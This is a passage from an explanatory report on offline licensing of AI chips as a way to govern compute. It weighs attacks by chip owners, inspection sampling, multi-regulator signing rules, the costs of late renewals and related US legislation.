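The change in the phone-home row may be the most useful. Software customers lose nothing by blocking reports to the vendor, so vendors learn little about offline use. The owner of a disconnected chip would have to bring a report from the chip to get a new license. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* proposes tying renewal to reports of a chip's activity or location. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a variant in which chips regularly submit records of their work and limit their own functions if they do not receive a confirmation in time.

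Refusing to renew a license also works without the owner having to install a cancellation. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that this is the only reliable way to turn off a chip remotely, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block any order to stop.

The largest difference from software licensing is that the owner cannot remove the license check by editing the code, because the hardware loads only firmware that the chipmaker has signed. An attacker has to find a flaw in the signed firmware, steal a key or physically alter the chip.

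Physical attacks are also hard to share. Anyone can copy a cracked program for free, but someone who has altered one chip has to start again on the next. A method that exploits a firmware flaw, however, might spread as easily as a cracked program.

### Old firmware and spent licenses

A chip's owner could load genuine firmware from before licensing began, much as a software user might keep an old version that accepts forged keys. The version check in step 1 prevents this if someone has raised the minimum version recorded on the chip. The factory can do that for new chips, but once a chip has been sold its owner has to do it, and the owner gains nothing from an update that can stop the chip.

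Petrie suggests making the warranty or favorable treatment in future chip purchases conditional on the update. Neither would persuade someone with smuggled chips to update. He also acknowledges that if a chipmaker releases one version with a flaw, any chip that has not been updated beyond that version can be exploited indefinitely. Regulators could ask for proof of an update before issuing more licenses, but an owner who can bypass the license check no longer needs licenses.

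Reusing a spent license resembles restoring an old copy of trusted storage. The defense against that can fail on a virtual machine, and Petrie's chip would be just as vulnerable if it kept its list of spent licenses in ordinary flash memory. Signing the list would not help, because an attacker could restore an earlier list and its signature would still be valid. Secure hardware helps because restoring a backup can't undo a burned fuse.

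Each license the chip accepts must have a higher number than the last, so an owner who carelessly loads license 13 before license 12 can never use license 12. The regulator can also use this rule to cancel stored licenses by issuing one with a much higher number, but only if the owner loads it.

### Copied IDs and false meter readings

Without a fixed device ID, an owner could use one license on thousands of chips. Software vendors have the same problem with network card addresses. Petrie wants each chip to have a unique ID that is very hard to modify. The ID need not be secret, because an owner who knows another chip's ID still cannot copy it onto their own chip.

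In a process called attestation, the chip reports facts about itself and signs the report with a private key that only it holds. Someone who extracted the key could forge reports, for instance that a chip had spent its licenses when it had not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* says it is unclear whether current chips could protect such a key from a physical attack.

Tampering with the chip's meter is like setting back a computer's clock, but it can't be done from a settings menu. An attacker might interfere with the wires that carry the count. Petrie's defense is to take several readings and, if they disagree, discard the rest of the license. An honest owner with a faulty sensor would then lose up to 6.8 days of work.

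The owner might also attack the chip without tampering with the meter, either by finding a way to use the chip that avoids the firmware's checks of the meter or by disabling the part that halts the chip. Both attacks amount to cracking the program. Petrie suggests tying the check to operations that the chip has to perform often, but says that how to protect the halting mechanism depends on how the chipmaker builds it.

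### Inspecting the chips

Petrie proposes unannounced inspections, which would let a regulator that doubted the reports confirm that chips are where they should be and show no signs of tampering. If some were missing, the regulator would issue no more licenses for them.

Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose an owner has secretly moved 100 of 10,000 chips elsewhere. If the inspectors pick 300 device IDs at random and ask to see those chips, the probability that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If the owner had moved only ten chips, the inspectors would have to ask for about 2,600 to have the same chance of finding one missing. Sampling works only if the owner cannot change the IDs on other chips to match the ones on the list.

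Ansari argues that regulators should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, much as nuclear inspectors use seals, rather than expect hardware that nobody can defeat. That goal is more realistic when a determined government holds the chip, but it requires inspectors with a right of entry. Software vendors have such a right, at least on paper, in their audit clauses.

### Leaked keys and several signers

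Like software that uses public-key signatures, an AI chip would contain only the key for checking the signatures. But anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could license every chip that trusted it. Stealing the chipmaker's firmware key would be as bad, since the thief could sign firmware with no license check. Petrie adds that someone could do the same by persuading an employee of the chipmaker to plant a flaw.

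He suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues consider possible rules for governments, under which a license might need signatures from any one member of the group, a majority or all of them.

The choice trades the risk of theft against the risk of obstruction. Suppose each of three regulators has a 5 percent chance of losing its key to thieves in a given year and a 5 percent chance of failing to sign on any given occasion, and that all these events are independent.

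| Rule | Chance that thieves can issue licenses | Chance that an owner cannot renew |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator only | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14.3% |

The two-of-three rule improves on a single regulator in both columns. As in a triad of license servers, two rival groups can't both reach the required number. But governments are less independent than servers. Two allies might refuse together in a dispute, and the third couldn't issue a license alone.

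Ansari considers such schemes speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or decided what should happen when a signer does not answer. If silence counts as refusal and every government must sign, one government can stall the others by doing nothing. If silence counts as consent after a deadline, an owner's allies could gain approval by keeping a regulator offline until the deadline passes.

### Stockpiled licenses

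Software customers who expect to be cut off can renew early, and the owner of AI chips could stockpile licenses for the same reason. Suppose each of 10,000 chips has a full license running and three more in storage. If the regulator stops issuing licenses that day, the owner can run all the chips for another 27 days, or a quarter of them at a time for 109 days. Device IDs prevent the owner from moving licenses between chips, but this makes little difference if the chips are all the same kind.

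Petrie proposes requiring an attestation that a chip has used up its old licenses before it receives more. The regulator could then cap the number of spare licenses. But an honest owner wants spares in case a delivery is late, and each one lengthens the time an owner can keep using the chip after being refused a new license. The regulator has to set the cap without knowing whether the owner is honest.

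Petrie sketches an alternative design for chips without secure memory. The chip generates a request containing random data, the owner sends it to the regulator, and the regulator signs it. The chip accepts only the answer to its own latest request, so stockpiling licenses signed in advance would be useless.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a stronger design based on the fresh request. The firmware version has single points of failure, and defeating one of them unlocks the whole chip. The new version would put thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in each chip. Each block would make its own request, check its own license and control a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as routing data or adding numbers.

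An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 would occupy about 0.5 percent of a chip the size of Nvidia's H100. He considers a secret project with $1 billion to spend and more than 10,000 chips to unlock. It could spend up to $100,000 a chip, which is probably more than the chip cost, so the design has to make attacks unreliable as well as expensive.

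The requests create a new difficulty for disconnected sites. Under the 2024 design, an owner can send a list of device IDs once, and after that the site only needs to receive licenses. With requests, every chip must send out new data for each renewal. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes a chip and accepts that this may worry the operators of isolated data centers. His estimate looks low for the largest version. If 10,000 blocks each sent a 128-bit (16-byte) random number, each chip would send 160 kilobytes. A site with 100,000 chips would export 16 gigabytes of apparently random data at every renewal, and its security staff could not easily tell whether someone had hidden secrets in it.

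Petrie also describes blocks that count their licenses in permanent memory instead of generating random numbers. Daily licenses for five years would take about 2,000 write-once bits. The regulator could work out each block's next number, so the site would not need to send anything. But the regulator could also sign licenses ahead of time, which would again make stockpiling possible.

Each block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on, so after even a short power cut, all the chips at an isolated site would have to wait for new licenses. If a courier needed 12 hours for the round trip, a one-minute power cut would stop the chips for half a day. Chips in the 2024 design could restart sooner by using a stored spare license.

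### When a renewal arrives late

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what a late license would cost a company training a large AI model. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as a typical number for frontier training. If each chip is worth an assumed $2 an hour, halting 100,000 of them would cost roughly $200,000 an hour, or $4.8 million a day. A lapse of three and a half days, like the one the Ohio Supercomputer Center attributed to a license renewal in 2017, would cost about $16.8 million.

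In most large training runs the chips exchange results after each step, so one chip with a failed license can hold up the others. If one renewal in 100,000 fails, a run with 100,000 chips has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure in each round of renewals. Companies already prepare for broken chips by keeping spares and regularly saving copies of the model. One failed license would then delay the run while the company swapped the chip and went back to the last saved copy. But if the regulator's office were closed and could not renew any licenses, the whole run would stop, and spare chips would not help because they would need licenses too.

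The table compares some remedies for 6.8-day licenses. It assumes that the regulator's refusal comes just after the chip has started a new license.

| Arrangement | How late a renewal can be without a halt | Longest full-speed use after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No spare license | Not at all | 6.8 days |
| Grace period of 24 hours | 1 day | 7.8 days |
| Reduced speed after the license ends | Not at all, at full speed | 6.8 days |
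| One spare license | 6.8 days | 13.6 days |
| Three spare licenses | 20.4 days | 27.2 days |

A grace period gives every owner an extra day, including an owner whose license the regulator has deliberately withheld. A 6.8-day license with a one-day grace period is equivalent to a 7.8-day license with an alarm after 6.8 days. The alarm is the useful part, and a chip with no grace period could still give one well before its license ran out.

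RAND's version of offline licensing, as Ansari describes it, cuts a chip to 1 percent of its performance when a license ends. If renewal is a day late, the chip does about 14 minutes' worth of normal work in that time. That would not rescue a training run, but it might be enough to save the model and find out what had gone wrong. Abaqus users might recognize the benefit of a program that waits instead of closing. A dishonest owner with 100,000 chips would keep the computing power of 1,000. Cutting chips to half speed instead would be easier on honest owners, but it would leave the dishonest one with the power of 50,000.

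Spare licenses seem the best remedy for ordinary delays. A single spare lets a renewal arrive almost a week late, which would have covered nearly all the license server outages described earlier. It also doubles the time an owner can keep using the chip after being refused a renewal, to two weeks, but that is still far less than the year that Synopsys' Chinese customers might have had. For requests that have to be fresh, Petrie recommends licenses that last for days and emergency routes such as satellite links or physical delivery.

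### Tests and legislation

Engineers have tested parts of this scheme, but not the licenses themselves. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of location checks on H100s. A chip proves its identity to a server at a known place, and its response time puts an upper limit on its distance from the server. The same proof of identity could support attestation, but the demonstration did not involve stopping a chip.

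Intel has sold something closer to a chip license through its On Demand program, which required customers to buy licenses to unlock certain functions in its processors. O'Gara and colleagues cite it as an example already in commercial use, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also cites it. The program shows that a chip can act on a license after the sale. But customers were paying for extra functions, and they had little reason to attack a processor that worked without them.

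The US bill closest to this subject is the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced AI chips. It would also make chipmakers report credible signs of diversion and have the Commerce Department study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A House committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Unnamed people quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* said congressional leaders had agreed late in 2026 to add it to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed.

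Supporters and critics of the Chip Security Act disagree over whether it could lead to chips with an off-switch. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's function. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that the Commerce Department would assess whether chips need such mechanisms. Both can be right, because a bill can call for a study of these mechanisms without requiring them, and the two may be describing different versions. Either way, the bill would not introduce offline licensing.

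The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would regulate AI developers instead of chips. Developers would have to be able to shut down their models, and the secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Disobeying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day. A critic quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) doubted that the government could use this power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion.

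Offline licensing would be slower still. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, define a kill switch as a means of rapidly shutting down a process that is contributing to an ongoing harm. A chip that has just started a 6.8-day license can keep running until the license expires, whatever the regulator decides. Offline licensing could therefore stop a training project that lasts months, but not an attack that takes an afternoon.

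### The case for and against

The mechanism would be most useful against theft and smuggling. A stolen chip would stop working when its licenses ran out, and a smuggler would have to keep deceiving the regulator instead of doing it once at the border. Governments might then let chipmakers sell to customers whom export rules now exclude, which Petrie sees as the chipmakers' main reason to cooperate. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to use the mechanism more widely, to pause the training of dangerous models. A regulator could renew licenses automatically in normal times and stop renewing them if the risks grew.

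How well this works depends on the owner. O'Gara and colleagues, following Aarne and colleagues, distinguish owners who spend little on attacks and fear discovery, owners who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and owners who don't care about being discovered. The firmware design might be enough for a company with a reputation and a chip order to protect. It is poorly suited to a government that has openly broken an agreement and can assign a national laboratory to attack the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the design's resistance to tampering as low, although they think it is easy to deploy.

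Better hardware would not help a regulator that had the wrong information. For more than five years, Cadence supplied a Chinese military university that was buying under another name. An issuer with the same false records would have kept signing licenses for the university's chips, and each attestation would have correctly shown a working chip held by an approved customer. Frequent renewals give a regulator more chances to notice a mistake, but not if the renewals are automatic, because nobody reviews them.

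A licensing system also gives attackers a new target, its signing keys. Petrie concludes that the chips would be permanently disabled if someone destroyed every copy of these keys, and he recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places. His later design builds the public key into the circuits so that nobody can change it. If thieves copied the private key, the regulator therefore could not replace the public key in chips already made. Using different keys for each batch of chips would limit the damage.

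Ansari considers politics a bigger obstacle to remote shutdown than engineering, because many countries would not accept a foreign authority having the power to turn off their data centers. Requiring several governments to sign might reassure some of them, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. A country that objected could keep using chips made before licensing began, or buy from a chipmaker that did not take part.

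For now, few companies can make the most advanced chips, so buyers have little choice. Petrie thought in 2024 that firmware licensing could be ready within a year. Ansari cites an estimate that licensing built into hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for the new chips to be in wide enough use. He expects the concentration in chipmaking to last about that long.
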